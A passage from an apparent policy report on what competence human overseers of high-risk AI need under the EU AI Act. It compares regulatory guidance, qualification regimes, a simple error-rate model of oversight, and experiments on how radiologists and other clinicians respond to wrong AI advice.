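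"Competence" can also mean official power in legal language. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), uses the word in this sense. Its example is a decision on a prisoner's request for parole, informed by an algorithm's prediction of the risk of reoffending. However much a prison officer knows about the prisoner, the officer lacks competence because only the judge can change the outcome.

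The Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) covers knowledge under a separate heading, preparation and training, where it says that disputing an automated diagnosis requires a health professional in the relevant specialty. It therefore asks for domain expertise, but doesn't base that requirement on the word "competence". This makes the GDPR wording weaker support for reading "competence" in Article 26(2) as expertise than it first appears. However, the GDPR wording and Article 26(2) both list authority separately, so "competence" would add little if it meant only power.

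The AEPD also considers whether reviewers have enough time. A reviewer who has to check 100 reports a day, each 100 pages long, would need to read about 21 pages a minute. Even an expert radiologist would fail under such conditions, and a hospital's competency matrix wouldn't show that lack of time was the cause.

The GDPR test already applies to banks, whereas Article 26 won't apply to credit scoring until December 2027. If a bank's loan officer can't evaluate a score and simply follows it, the decision may count as solely automated. The bank may then make it only in limited circumstances, such as with the applicant's explicit consent, and must provide safeguards. In the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that the company supplying a score can itself be making an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

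The 2018 guidelines do not bind courts, but data protection authorities use them when applying the GDPR, which is binding. The AEPD's article is advice on how to carry out the assessment. Neither sets a minimum number of errors a reviewer must catch, because the test is whether a person really took part in the decision.

### The Dutch guidance

The Dutch Data Protection Authority is clearer than the 2018 guidelines about what reviewers have to know. In its March 2025 consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), it expects them to have the knowledge and skills required to make the decision, plus a general understanding of how the algorithm reaches its results. One of the draft's questions for organisations is "Would assessors be able to make the decision without the algorithm?"

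This question is demanding and probably the most useful one in any of these documents. The hospital's administrator fails this test. A good loan officer passes, since banks assessed borrowers long before they had credit-scoring software, but passing doesn't show that the officer is more accurate than the score.

The Dutch Data Protection Authority accepts that one person may not be able to master both the decision and the algorithm, particularly in medicine. It suggests a "team-in-the-loop", in which the people who decide the case work with colleagues who can evaluate the algorithm. The hospital's radiologist and technician would be such a team. The radiologist would not need to become a software specialist, but the two would have to share what they know. If the technician learns that an update has made the system worse on dense tissue and never tells the radiologist, the hospital gets little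 benefit from their combined knowledge.

The draft also includes practical checks. Reviewers can decide several cases before they see the algorithm's output, so that the organisation can compare their decisions with it. The organisation can also add randomly chosen people to the algorithm's list for investigation. A bank's fraud team, for example, would then know that some customers were on its list by chance and could not assume that all of them were suspicious. The random cases might also reveal fraud that the system had missed.

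The authority calls the draft a tool rather than a checklist, since some questions will not suit every process. It released the finished guidance on 23 July 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) describes the guidance as a framework with four pillars. The guidance concerns the GDPR and is not itself binding, but the same authority enforces the GDPR in the Netherlands, so a Dutch bank would be unwise to ignore it.

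### The German list of what Article 4 does not require

Much of the Bundesnetzagentur's guidance on the general AI literacy duty in Article 4 concerns what organisations don't have to do. They don't have to guarantee a specific level of literacy, use standardised training, obtain certificates, appoint an AI officer or undergo regular advance checks by the supervisory authorities.

A hospital could apply most of this list to Article 26(2), which also doesn't mention certificates, standardised courses or an AI officer. The exception is the level of competence, because an overseer must actually reach it.

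The Bundesnetzagentur also suggests training in three stages. Staff would start with the basics of data and AI, then learn about the technology and risks of the systems their organisation uses, and finish with role-specific training on technical, legal or ethical aspects. The regulator describes this content as neither binding nor exhaustive. A hospital could adapt the last stage to radiology, but a few sessions would not give an administrator a radiologist's expertise.

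### Technical standards on human oversight

Standards could in principle cover competence in more detail than the Act does. At the Commission's request, European standards bodies are writing technical standards to support the Act. Once the EU lists one of these in its Official Journal as a harmonised standard, systems that follow it are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. Providers can still comply in other ways.

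The draft standard on human oversight is prEN 18229-3, which the German standards body, DIN, released on 7 August 2026 and left open for comment until 7 October. Its contents list, in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has a heading on competency requirements only for people who manually review remote biometric identifications, which matches the two-person check in Article 14(5). The headings for overseers in general cover training material, help with interpreting outputs, and awareness of automation bias and testing for it. One clause concerns the review of oversight assignments, which could be relevant to who is suitable.

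That is less surprising because the draft is primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, and is not specific to any sector, according to the *AI trustworthiness framework* from BSI, the British standards body. The presumption of conformity in Article 40 of the Act covers the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, but not deployers' duties under Article 26. Even a detailed harmonised standard on oversight would therefore not give a hospital a presumption that its overseer was competent.

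The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are working on a separate document, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), which is meant for all types of organisation and was open for comment until February 2026. As guidance, it would recommend practices rather than impose requirements. Both oversight documents were still under development in July 2026, according to *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), an overview from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité.

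The same overview lists a finished European standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists. An earlier draft, CEN/CENELEC's *Competence requirements for AI ethicists professionals* (2024), sorts the competence they need into knowledge, skills and attitudes and links these to their tasks. No equivalent European standard exists for overseers, although the AI Act requires them and doesn't require ethicists. The same format would suit overseers well, since the task reading also begins with what a person has to do.

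Progress on harmonised standards has been slow. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced the first one for high-risk AI, on quality management, on 19 October 2026. Outsiders also have trouble following the work. On 27 November, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness, and DIN charges at least €105.20 for the draft standard on oversight. A small clinic may find it hard to look up what its supplier will have to provide.

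### How other laws specify qualifications

Other EU laws often set out the qualifications for a job in much more detail than the AI Act does. Under Article 15 of the Medical Device Regulation, a manufacturer must have at least one person responsible for regulatory compliance, whose duties include checking technical documentation and incident reporting. That person needs a degree or equivalent qualification in law, medicine, pharmacy, engineering or another relevant scientific field, plus a year's professional experience in regulatory affairs or quality management for medical devices. Four years of such experience can replace the degree. Small manufacturers may use someone from outside the company.

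The company that makes the mammography system must therefore employ or retain someone with specified qualifications to manage its documentation. The AI Act sets no comparable minimum qualifications for the person at the hospital who may be the last to see a wrong label before it affects a patient. National rules on who may practise medicine could fill this gap in hospitals, but no similar licensing rules exist for many people who review job applications.

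Article 15 has an obvious weakness as a model, because it relies on years of experience and diplomas without testing competence, and someone can work for four years without doing the job well. Still, four years in the field is better evidence of domain expertise than an afternoon course, because the person will have seen many real cases and some of their consequences.

The GDPR takes a looser approach to data protection officers, who advise organisations on data protection and monitor their compliance. Under Article 37(5), an organisation must choose its officer for their professional qualities, "in particular, expert knowledge of data protection law and practices", and their ability to carry out the tasks of the role. The GDPR does not require a degree, an exam or a minimum number of years of experience. According to recital 97, the level of knowledge needed depends on the organisation's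 data processing and the protection the data need, so a hospital with millions of patient records needs a more expert officer than a small shop. Article 38(2) adds that the organisation must give the officer the resources to maintain that knowledge.

The wording is close to Article 26(2) under the task reading, except that this wording names the field of expertise. Recital 91 of the AI Act also uses "in particular", followed by AI literacy.

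Airline pilots face the strictest of these rules. An Airbus A320 pilot needs a professional licence, which shows that they can fly, and a type rating, which shows that they can fly that type of aircraft. These correspond roughly to what this report calls domain expertise and system knowledge, and neither can replace the other. To earn the rating, the pilot takes an approved course, then passes a theory exam and a skills test with an examiner, usually in a simulator. The skills test includes handling failures, such as losing an engine during take-off. The rating expires after a year unless the pilot passes another check, and airlines generally also have to test their crews about every six months.

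A training certificate usually shows that someone attended a course and perhaps answered some questions at the end. The pilot's repeated check tests whether they can still fly that aircraft when something goes wrong. The equivalent for the radiologist would be a regular test on scans that this system had labelled wrongly, with a pass mark and a deadline for retaking it.

Even a strict regime can test the wrong things. The pilots of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, held ratings for their Airbus A330, but the EDPS attributes their failure to respond effectively in part to an inadequate understanding of the automated systems, combined with reliance on them. A test gives good evidence only about the kinds of failure it includes, so a hospital that tested its overseers on obvious tumours would learn little about how they handle faint ones.

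### Whether one law can set qualifications for every field

The main objection to copying any of these rules is that the AI Act applies across sectors. Device compliance, data protection and flying are each a single field, whereas a list of qualifications for overseers would have to cover every high-risk use and would go out of date whenever someone found a new one. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) argues that, because the Act covers many sectors, organisations have to apply it with each sector in mind and alongside other law, which for recruitment includes employment and anti-discrimination law. The Bundesnetzagentur likewise defends the lack of fixed training formats under Article 4 by saying that there is "no one-size-fits-all solution".

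The objection is right that no legislature could sensibly write into one article how many years of experience a recruiter or a radiologist needs. But the Act could impose a general duty that names no profession. It could require every deployer to check, before assigning an overseer and at intervals afterwards, that the person can recognise the system's typical substantive errors in the field where the deployer uses it. This duty would still be hard to apply where nobody can say for certain which outputs were wrong, as with the bank's rejected applicants.

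Under EU aviation law, the manufacturer of a new aircraft type proposes the minimum training syllabus and the EU's aviation safety agency approves it, so the legislation doesn't have to set out a course for every aircraft. AI providers could do something similar in their instructions for use, by stating which errors an overseer must be able to catch and supplying examples to test overseers with. But most providers of Annex III systems assess their own compliance, so nobody outside the company would normally check before the sale whether it had asked too little of the overseer.

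## Theory: what an overseer must know to catch a wrong output

A provider can't state which errors an overseer must be able to catch, and a hospital can't test for them, without first knowing how people catch errors. Part of the answer comes from research on effective oversight, and another part from simple arithmetic.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) takes the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. It argues that an overseer is effective if and only if they meet four conditions. The first is causal power, the ability to change what the system does or what follows from it, which a broken stop button does not provide. The second is epistemic access, meaning "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation". The third is self-control, the ability to choose an action and carry it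 out, which a radiologist at the end of a double shift may lack. The fourth is fitting intentions, which even a brilliant radiologist lacks if they click through the queue to get home early.

Sterz and colleagues do not include competence among the four conditions. They reason that a competent person knows what to do and is able to do it, so the conditions already cover most of what competence means. They add that someone without the necessary competence is unlikely to be effective. They read Article 26(2) of the AI Act as requiring epistemic access and causal power.

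To have epistemic access, an overseer must know what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions are available, what each would lead to and which result would be best. With the suspicious mammogram, the technician knows how to reverse the "benign" label but not whether to. An overseer needs only sufficient knowledge, not perfect knowledge. The account deliberately leaves "sufficient" vague because different systems demand different amounts, which fits the task reading of Article 26(2) well.

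Sterz and colleagues also treat training and domain expertise as separate aids to oversight. They expect training to help with all four conditions, and expertise to help mainly with knowledge and sometimes with causal power. They suggest, for example, that doctors with long experience of diagnosing a disease may be better at noticing when a system gets the diagnosis wrong. Their argument is conceptual, and they accept that parts of it need empirical testing. They also point out that Article 14(4) requires overseers to be able to interpret the system's output but doesn't mention its input, which in the hospital example is the scan.

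### Signs about the system and judgment of the case

An overseer can come to doubt an output in two ways. They can notice signs that the system may be wrong, such as unusual input, low confidence or a known weakness, or they can judge the case independently and reach a different answer.

*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) reports a small study in which 26 people thought aloud while using AI predictions to guess whether someone earned more than $50,000, or what profession a short biography described. Some participants overrode the system because they had a strong view of their own. One ignored a prediction because they knew that truck drivers who haul private goods can earn a lot. Others noticed signs that the system was unreliable, such as its past mistakes about similar people.

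Another group found fault with the system's explanation. One participant saw that the system had picked up the word "university" in a biography but missed "adjunct", and concluded that the person's main job was probably not professor. Finding this flaw in the explanation depended on knowing what an adjunct is. Participants who had only a weak view of the answer tended to defer to the system unless they found evidence against it. Most of the 26 participants had plenty of experience with machine learning, and the tasks needed no special expertise, so the study is better evidence of how people reason than of how often each approach works.

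Signs that the system is working poorly can be very useful to an overseer. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical hiring tool that transcribes recorded interviews and scores the applicants. Poor audio and unfamiliar accents cause transcription errors, which can lower the score. With a warning tool that tracks these errors, someone who knows nothing about the job can see that a score is based on a garbled transcript, but they can't tell whether the applicant is any good. In the example, a hiring manager trained to judge applicants ignores the score and assesses the applicant independently.

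Knowing a system's weak spots helps in a similarly limited way. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* discusses "error boundaries", the conditions under which a system tends to fail, and gives the example of a doctor who knows that an algorithm does badly on patients with particular symptoms. This knowledge helps most when the system always fails under those conditions, but usually it fails only sometimes. In the earlier screening example, the system wrongly cleared 6 women with cancer among 8,952 benign labels. Suppose that 4 of the 6 were among 3,000 cleared women with dense breasts. An overseer who knew this could focus on that group, but only one in 750 of its labels would be wrong. Reversing all 3,000 labels would find 4 cancers and send 2,996 healthy women for more tests.

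Some errors give no sign. The EDPS warns that automated systems often cannot reliably assess the limits of their own capabilities, and that explanations tend to clarify routine decisions rather than reveal where a model fails. An apparent sign of error can also accompany a correct output. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that monitoring needs a signal that separates bad actions from merely unusual ones. For example, a scan of a patient with an implant may differ greatly from the software's usual inputs and still get the right label.

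Independent judgment works even when the system's confidence score is high, because it relies on the scan and not on the score. But an expert can't see a tumour that doesn't show up in the image, and may miss the same faint tumours as the software. To keep the judgment independent, Sterz and colleagues suggest that overseers could make up their minds before they see the system's output, because people who see it first become more aware of evidence that agrees with it.

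| What goes wrong in the mammography system | Can signs about the system reveal it? | Can a radiologist's own reading reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| A blurred image leads to an unreliable label | Yes, if someone monitors image quality | Often |
| The system misses a visible cancer in dense tissue | They narrow the search | Yes |
| The system confidently misses a visible cancer in an ordinary scan | No | Yes |
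| An update slightly raises the number of missed cancers | Yes, over many scans | Hardly ever from one scan |
| The cancer does not show in the image | No | No |

AI literacy mainly helps with the middle column, because it gives people general reasons to doubt a system. In the study by Chen and colleagues, such reasons, for instance that models can be biased, came mainly from participants with machine-learning experience. These reasons apply to correct outputs as well, like the administrator's doubts about the benign label. System knowledge is more useful because it can show where errors cluster.

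The exam software is an exception, because almost anyone can watch the video and see that a "suspicious movement" was a sneeze.

### When an overseer reduces errors

An overseer can introduce errors by overriding correct outputs. In a simple model, whether oversight reduces errors overall depends on three quantities: the system's error rate *e*, the share *h* of its errors that the overseer corrects, and the share *f* of its correct outputs that the overseer wrongly overrides. The remaining errors are those the overseer left uncorrected and those the overseer introduced.

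Final error rate = *e*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Oversight helps only if this is lower than *e*. Subtracting the errors left alone from both sides gives (1 − *e*)*f* < *eh*, which rearranges to:

*h*/*f* > (1 − *e*)/*e*

The left side measures how well the overseer targets overrides at wrong outputs. The right side is the number of correct outputs for every wrong one. If a system is right nine times for each time it is wrong, the overseer must be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong output as a correct one.

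Suppose a hospital's AI system is wrong 10% of the time. An expert corrects 60% of its errors and wrongly overrides 3% of its correct outputs. In 1,000 cases there are 100 errors, of which the expert corrects 60 and leaves 40. The expert also wrongly overrides 27 of the 900 correct outputs, which makes 67 errors in all, or 6.7%. A generalist, who has AI literacy but no domain expertise, corrects 30% of the errors and wrongly overrides 5% of the correct outputs. That leaves 70 errors and adds 45, for a final rate of 11.5%, which is higher than the 10% the hospital would have with no overseer.

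| Overseer | System's error rate | *h*/*f* | Ratio needed | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert (*h* = 60%, *f* = 3%) | 10% | 20 | 9 | 6.7% |
| Generalist (*h* = 30%, *f* = 5%) | 10% | 6 | 9 | 11.5% |
| Expert | 2% | 20 | 49 | 3.7% |
| Generalist | 2% | 6 | 49 | 6.3% |

These figures are illustrative, and only experiments can show how well real overseers perform. With different figures, having the generalist could be better than having no overseer. The generalist in this example would improve on no overseer if the system were wrong more than about 14% of the time, and the expert would do so if it were wrong more than about 4.8% of the time.

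In the 2% rows, the expert who was so useful before nearly doubles the number of errors. The expert is equally skilled, but there are far more correct outputs to spoil and far fewer errors to fix. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in 1983, in a passage that the EDPS quotes. She argued that if an organisation installs a system because it does the job better than the operator, it makes little sense to ask the operator to check that the system is working well. *Humanwashing* (2026) cites a review of more than a hundred studies that fits this pattern. People and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, but there were gains where the AI did not outperform people.

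### Why more suspicion is not enough

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, use signal detection theory to separate sensitivity from response bias, both of which generic training could change. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell wrong outputs from right ones. Response bias is how readily the person reports an error, given the evidence they perceive. Training that tries to raise the generalist's low detection rate by making them more suspicious targets response bias. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which applies the theory to AI models that oversee other AI, calls correct rejections "hits" and mistaken ones "false alarms". These correspond to *h* and *f*.

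A more suspicious overseer reverses a larger share of the wrong outputs (*h*) but also a larger share of the correct ones (*f*). In the extreme case, an overseer reverses one output in five at random, so *h* and *f* are both 20%. The ratio of *h* to *f* is then 1, and the reversals help only if the system is wrong more than half the time. Greater sensitivity, meaning a better ability to tell wrong outputs from correct ones, can raise *h* without raising *f*.

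The textbook version of the theory assumes that the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width. Under that assumption, the generalist would have to override roughly 19% of the correct outputs to match the expert in correcting 60% of the errors. If the system is wrong 10% of the time, the final error rate would be about 21%. The generalist would do best by overriding very rarely, which would only reduce the error rate from 10% to about 9.7%.

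A course on automation bias probably mostly changes response bias. It could greatly help a radiologist who has grown too trusting of the software, because the radiologist already has the sensitivity to use the extra suspicion well. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that AI recommendations can shift how much evidence an analyst considers sufficient, so even a skilled overseer may need to adjust that threshold.

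The same calculation shows why experts need system knowledge. The expert who raised the 2% error rate to 3.7% overrode an accurate system on too little evidence. If the expert knew the error rate and overrode only in the clearest cases, they would correct about 22% of the errors and spoil about 0.2% of the correct outputs. The final error rate would be about 1.7%, slightly lower than the system's own 2%. Besides the domain expertise to tell good outputs from bad, experts need to know how often the system fails so they can judge how sure to be before overriding it.

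### Unequal costs, selective review and other complications

The basic model assumes that each case has two possible answers, that all errors are equally bad and that the overseer reviews every case.

When there are only two possible answers, an overseer who rejects the wrong one is left with the right one. But a ranking of 200 job applicants can be wrong in many ways, so a recruiter may rightly reject the system's ranking and then produce another bad one. If the expert in the example notices 60% of the errors but finds the right answer in only half of those cases, *h* is 30%. With a system that is wrong 10% of the time, the final error rate is then 9.7%, hardly better than with no overseer.

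The two kinds of error are not equally bad in mammography. Among the 8,952 benign labels, an error the overseer doesn't catch is a missed cancer, while a wrong override means more tests for a healthy woman. If a missed cancer is *k* times as bad, oversight helps when *h*/*f* exceeds (1 − *e*)/(*ek*). There are 1,491 correct benign labels for each wrong one, so if both errors counted equally, *h*/*f* would have to exceed 1,491, and the expert's ratio is only 20. But the expert would find between three and four of the six cancers and recall about 268 healthy women, or roughly 75 for each cancer found. The expert's oversight is therefore worthwhile if missing a cancer is more than about 75 times as bad as an unnecessary recall. For the generalist, the threshold is about 250 times.

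The harm a wrong override would cause can also be a reason not to override. When the system labels a scan suspicious, a wrong override sends a woman with cancer home. An overseer who sensibly reverses benign labels on modest evidence should demand much stronger evidence before reversing suspicious ones.

Selective review can make the expert useful even when only 2% of outputs are wrong. Suppose the system marks 100 of its 1,000 outputs as low-confidence, and 12 of its 20 errors are among them. The error rate among the marked outputs is 12%, so the overseer needs a ratio of only about 7. If the expert reviews just these cases, they correct about seven errors and spoil about three correct outputs, and the overall error rate falls to about 1.5%. The generalist would still do slightly more harm than good. Signs about the system are most useful for choosing which cases an expert should judge.

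The AI made the other eight errors with high confidence, so nobody reviews them. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) found a similar limit in a simulation of checks on US food-assistance payments. Even when the AI flagged every error of the types it could detect, reviewing only flagged cases met the target in 21 jurisdictions. Adding ordinary review, which can find errors in unflagged cases, raised the number to 27. So a hospital that reviews mainly low-confidence scans should probably also review a random sample of high-confidence ones.

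The calculation also assumes that the expert does as well on low-confidence cases as on others, which may be optimistic because cases that are hard for the system are often hard for people too. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that people who saw a model's two leading answers to low-confidence questions adopted its wrong suggestions 61% of the time.

Sometimes there is no agreed error rate to put into the model. Langer and colleagues point out that an overseer can detect unfair outputs only after someone has chosen a standard of fairness. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* adds that definitions of fairness cannot all be satisfied at once. Two careful recruiters could therefore disagree about which rankings are wrong. More domain expertise or AI literacy would not settle the disagreement, so the deployer has to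 tell its overseers which standard to apply.

This model of oversight also requires separate outputs that a person can accept or reject. It suits a label or a score better than an AI agent, which may take dozens of small actions an hour. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that checking every action would defeat the point of using an agent, and that checking only overall patterns may catch harm too late. They propose that people also set rules in advance, including when the agent must stop and ask. Someone still has to know the field well enough to write sensible rules. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) describes a related problem with general-purpose AI in policing. A person can check whether a narrow tool's score makes sense in the wider context, but this becomes much harder when the AI takes over the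 analysis.

### Dividing oversight between technical and domain staff

Recent research frameworks divide oversight much as the Dutch Data Protection Authority's "team-in-the-loop" does. Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, say that overseers can be domain experts, or people without expertise in the system's task who are trained to detect AI failures. In their medical example, one person monitors the system's technical functions across many cases while medical professionals evaluate individual outputs.

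Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into three layers. In the real-time layer, a radiologist corrects a particular patient's report. In the systemic layer, a developer or technician watches results over days or weeks and may have the system retrained. The compliance layer consists of checks that everyone meets their legal and contractual duties. One person can hold roles in more than one layer.

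This division makes sense under the model because radiologists can improve *h* and *f* one scan at a time, while technical staff can lower *e* itself. If the technician discovers that an update has made the system worse and has it reversed, every later patient benefits, including those whose scans nobody would have questioned. The technician can also tell the radiologists how often the system is currently wrong, so that they know how much evidence to demand before overriding it. Neither framework supports treating a monitoring dashboard as a substitute for domain expertise.

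The main objection to splitting the role is that errors can be missed because no one takes responsibility for them. In their hiring example, Gaube and colleagues found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. In their air traffic control example, they warn that oversight may fail because it is unclear what the controller and the supervisor are each responsible for. The EDPS, drawing on Johann Laux's work, also notes that collective decisions can reduce individual bias but do not guarantee greater competence.

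Some errors are hard to catch even when everyone does their job. Suppose an update causes the mammography system to miss one rare type of tumour. Each radiologist sees perhaps one such case a month, corrects the label and thinks of it as an ordinary miss. The technician sees the share of benign labels rise by a few hundredths of a percentage point, which looks like chance. The radiologists and the technician have enough evidence to find the fault only if they combine it.

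The obvious remedy is to make them share it. In Gaube and colleagues' framework, overseers in one layer pass warnings and information to the other layers. The radiologists could record the reason for every override, and the technician could look for patterns, so three or four corrections of the same rare tumour might prompt an investigation. But the log would contain only the errors the radiologists noticed. If they miss the tumours too, the technician will see no pattern until the patients come back with symptoms.

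## Experiments comparing experts and novices given wrong AI advice

To measure how often people miss wrong AI outputs, researchers give people with different levels of expertise the same cases, with advice the researchers know is wrong, and count how many reject it. Experts usually do better than novices, but their advantage varies a lot, and in some studies even experts followed much of the wrong advice.

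### The mammography experiment

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with the help of a supposed AI system. For each scan, the system suggested a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging, and the radiologist then chose one. For example, category 2 means a harmless finding and category 5 means probable cancer. The category helps doctors decide what to do next but is not a diagnosis, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America.

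The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the readers a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table shows the results alongside each group's experience of reading mammograms. The information on experience comes from *Incorrect AI Advice May Affect Accuracy of Mammogram Readings* (2023), an article on breastcancer.org.

| Readers | Experience with mammograms | Accuracy with correct suggestions | Accuracy with wrong suggestions | Share of accuracy kept |
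|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 0–2 months | 79.7% | 19.8% | 25% |
| 11 moderately experienced | About 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% | 31% |
| 5 very experienced | About 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% | 55% |

The groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestions were correct. A hospital that tested its readers only on scans its system had labelled correctly might therefore conclude that a beginner was as good as a specialist. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced readers were more than twice as accurate as the inexperienced ones, but even they chose the wrong category more than half the time. The inexperienced readers were also significantly more likely than either of the other groups to follow a suggestion that made a scan look worse than it was, which in a clinic could lead to unnecessary biopsies.

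The figures of about 80% don't measure how well the readers would have done alone, because they were given correct suggestions. Nobody read scans without suggestions, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference in accuracy is due to wrong advice doing harm and how much to correct advice helping. For instance, if the very experienced readers would have been right 65% of the time unaided, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 20 percentage points and correct ones raised it by about 17.

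No working AI system produced the suggestions, so the researchers could choose exactly which ones would be wrong, but the errors may not resemble those of a real product. The error rate of 12 in 40, or 30%, was also far higher than a hospital would be likely to accept. A high rate makes an experiment more practical, since a reader in the earlier screening example would have to check roughly 18,000 benign labels to encounter 12 errors.

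The earlier formula calculates the final error rate from *h*, the share of errors corrected, and *f*, the share of correct outputs spoiled. For the very experienced readers, *h* was 45.5% and *f* was 17.7%. If 30% of the suggestions are wrong, their final error rate is about 29%, barely below the system's own 30%. For the inexperienced readers it is about 38%, so accepting every suggestion would produce fewer errors. This comparison may be a little unfair to the readers, because radiologists can reasonably disagree about whether a finding belongs in category 2 or category 3.

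### Specialists, residents and radiographers

In a study of brain scans, specialists resisted wrong advice much better. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists read 20 scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with and once without commercial software that looks for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels that can burst). In half of the scans, the software had marked at least one harmless spot as an aneurysm.

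The three least experienced readers were residents (doctors training to be radiologists) with at most a year in neuroradiology. Without the software, they rated the harmless spots as certainly not aneurysms in 19 of 30 readings. With it, they did so in 7 of 30, and they recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans instead of 9. Among three certified general radiologists, "certainly not" ratings fell from 18 to 14, which could easily be chance. Three certified neuroradiologists gave that rating 19 times both with and without the software.

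The software also helped the residents, who found 69% of the real aneurysms on their own and all of them with its help. A missed aneurysm can kill, while a false alarm often leads only to another scan, so a hospital might accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer aneurysms. But the residents improved because the software was right about the real aneurysms, and they were poor at noticing when it was wrong.

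Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, compared ten radiology residents in their first three years with ten in their fourth or fifth year, all of whom had completed a rotation in breast imaging. The residents read descriptions of 15 invented patients, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer, and recommended what to do next. Each case had two versions, one with a sensible estimate and one with an estimate off by at least 33 percentage points, and each resident saw only one of them.

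With wrong estimates, the early residents' accuracy fell from 77.3% to 45.3%, while the advanced residents' accuracy fell only from 90.7% to 89.3%. For patients with cancer, misleadingly low estimates cut the early residents' accuracy from 92% to 48%. The advanced residents were also more suspicious of the wrong estimates. Their median confidence in the AI fell from 5 out of 5 for sensible estimates to 1 for wrong ones, while the early residents' fell from 4 to 3.

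This is the best result for experts in any of these studies, but the task left out a large part of a radiologist's job. The residents read reports that already described the image, so they only had to know what the findings meant, whereas the reader in the earlier hospital example has to find the faint patch first.

Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested 54 radiography students and 40 qualified radiographers, the professionals who take X-rays. Each looked at three examinations of arms or hands, decided whether anything was wrong, and then saw a real AI system's assessment. The system was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations in the study. When it was wrong, its advice lowered the students' accuracy from 59.0% to 49.4% and the radiographers' from 68.6% to 64.3%.

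The difference in accuracy between students and radiographers was not statistically significant, and the comparison after wrong advice was based on only 53 answers from students and 39 from radiographers. More than 40% of participants used a mobile phone, which is poorly suited to finding hairline fractures. However, students changed their minds significantly more often than radiographers, after 32.7% of the AI's diagnoses compared with 19.3%.

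### Radiologists and other physicians

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) reports a much larger experiment, with 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training than radiologists in reading them. Everyone received eight cases with a suggested diagnosis, which was wrong in two of them. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

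Wrong advice lowered both groups' performance by similar amounts, about 40 percentage points for the radiologists and 38 for the other physicians. Expertise still seems to have given some protection, because the radiologists started from a higher level. The published figures imply that they accepted about 90% of the correct diagnoses and rejected about 50% of the wrong ones, compared with 75% and 38% for the other physicians. If a quarter of the advice is wrong, as it was here, radiologists would reduce the error rate from 25% to about 20%, while the other physicians would raise it to about 34%.

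These figures measure how often physicians in both groups noticed a wrong diagnosis, and somewhat overstate how often they corrected it. The researchers counted any rejection of a wrong diagnosis as correct, even if the physician's alternative was also wrong.

Labelling the advice as AI-generated made no difference to accuracy. Radiologists rated the same advice as worse when they thought it came from AI, but they followed it just as often. This casts doubt on training that tries to make people more sceptical of AI, because these radiologists' scepticism didn't change their decisions. It also suggests that part of the problem is deference to advice in general, which a course on AI may not address.

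Two cases are too few to identify physicians who are especially easy to mislead. Among the radiologists, 27.5% accepted both wrong diagnoses and 28.3% rejected both. Among the other physicians, 41.7% accepted both and 17.3% rejected both. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of rejecting each wrong diagnosis, about a quarter would accept both and a quarter would reject both, which is close to what happened. That may be one reason why none of the traits the researchers measured predicted who would be misled.

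The table below applies the earlier test to these experiments. A group improves on the advice only if its *h*/*f* exceeds the ratio in the last column.

| Study and group | Right despite wrong advice (*h*) | Wrong despite correct advice (*f*) | *h*/*f* | Ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues: inexperienced | 20% | 20% | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| Dratsch and colleagues: moderately experienced | 25% | 19% | 1.3 | 2.3 |
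| Dratsch and colleagues: very experienced | 46% | 18% | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: early residents | 45% | 23% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: advanced residents | 89% | 9% | 9.6 | 1.0 |
| Rainey and colleagues: students | 49% | 43% | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Rainey and colleagues: radiographers | 64% | 35% | 1.8 | 1.3 |
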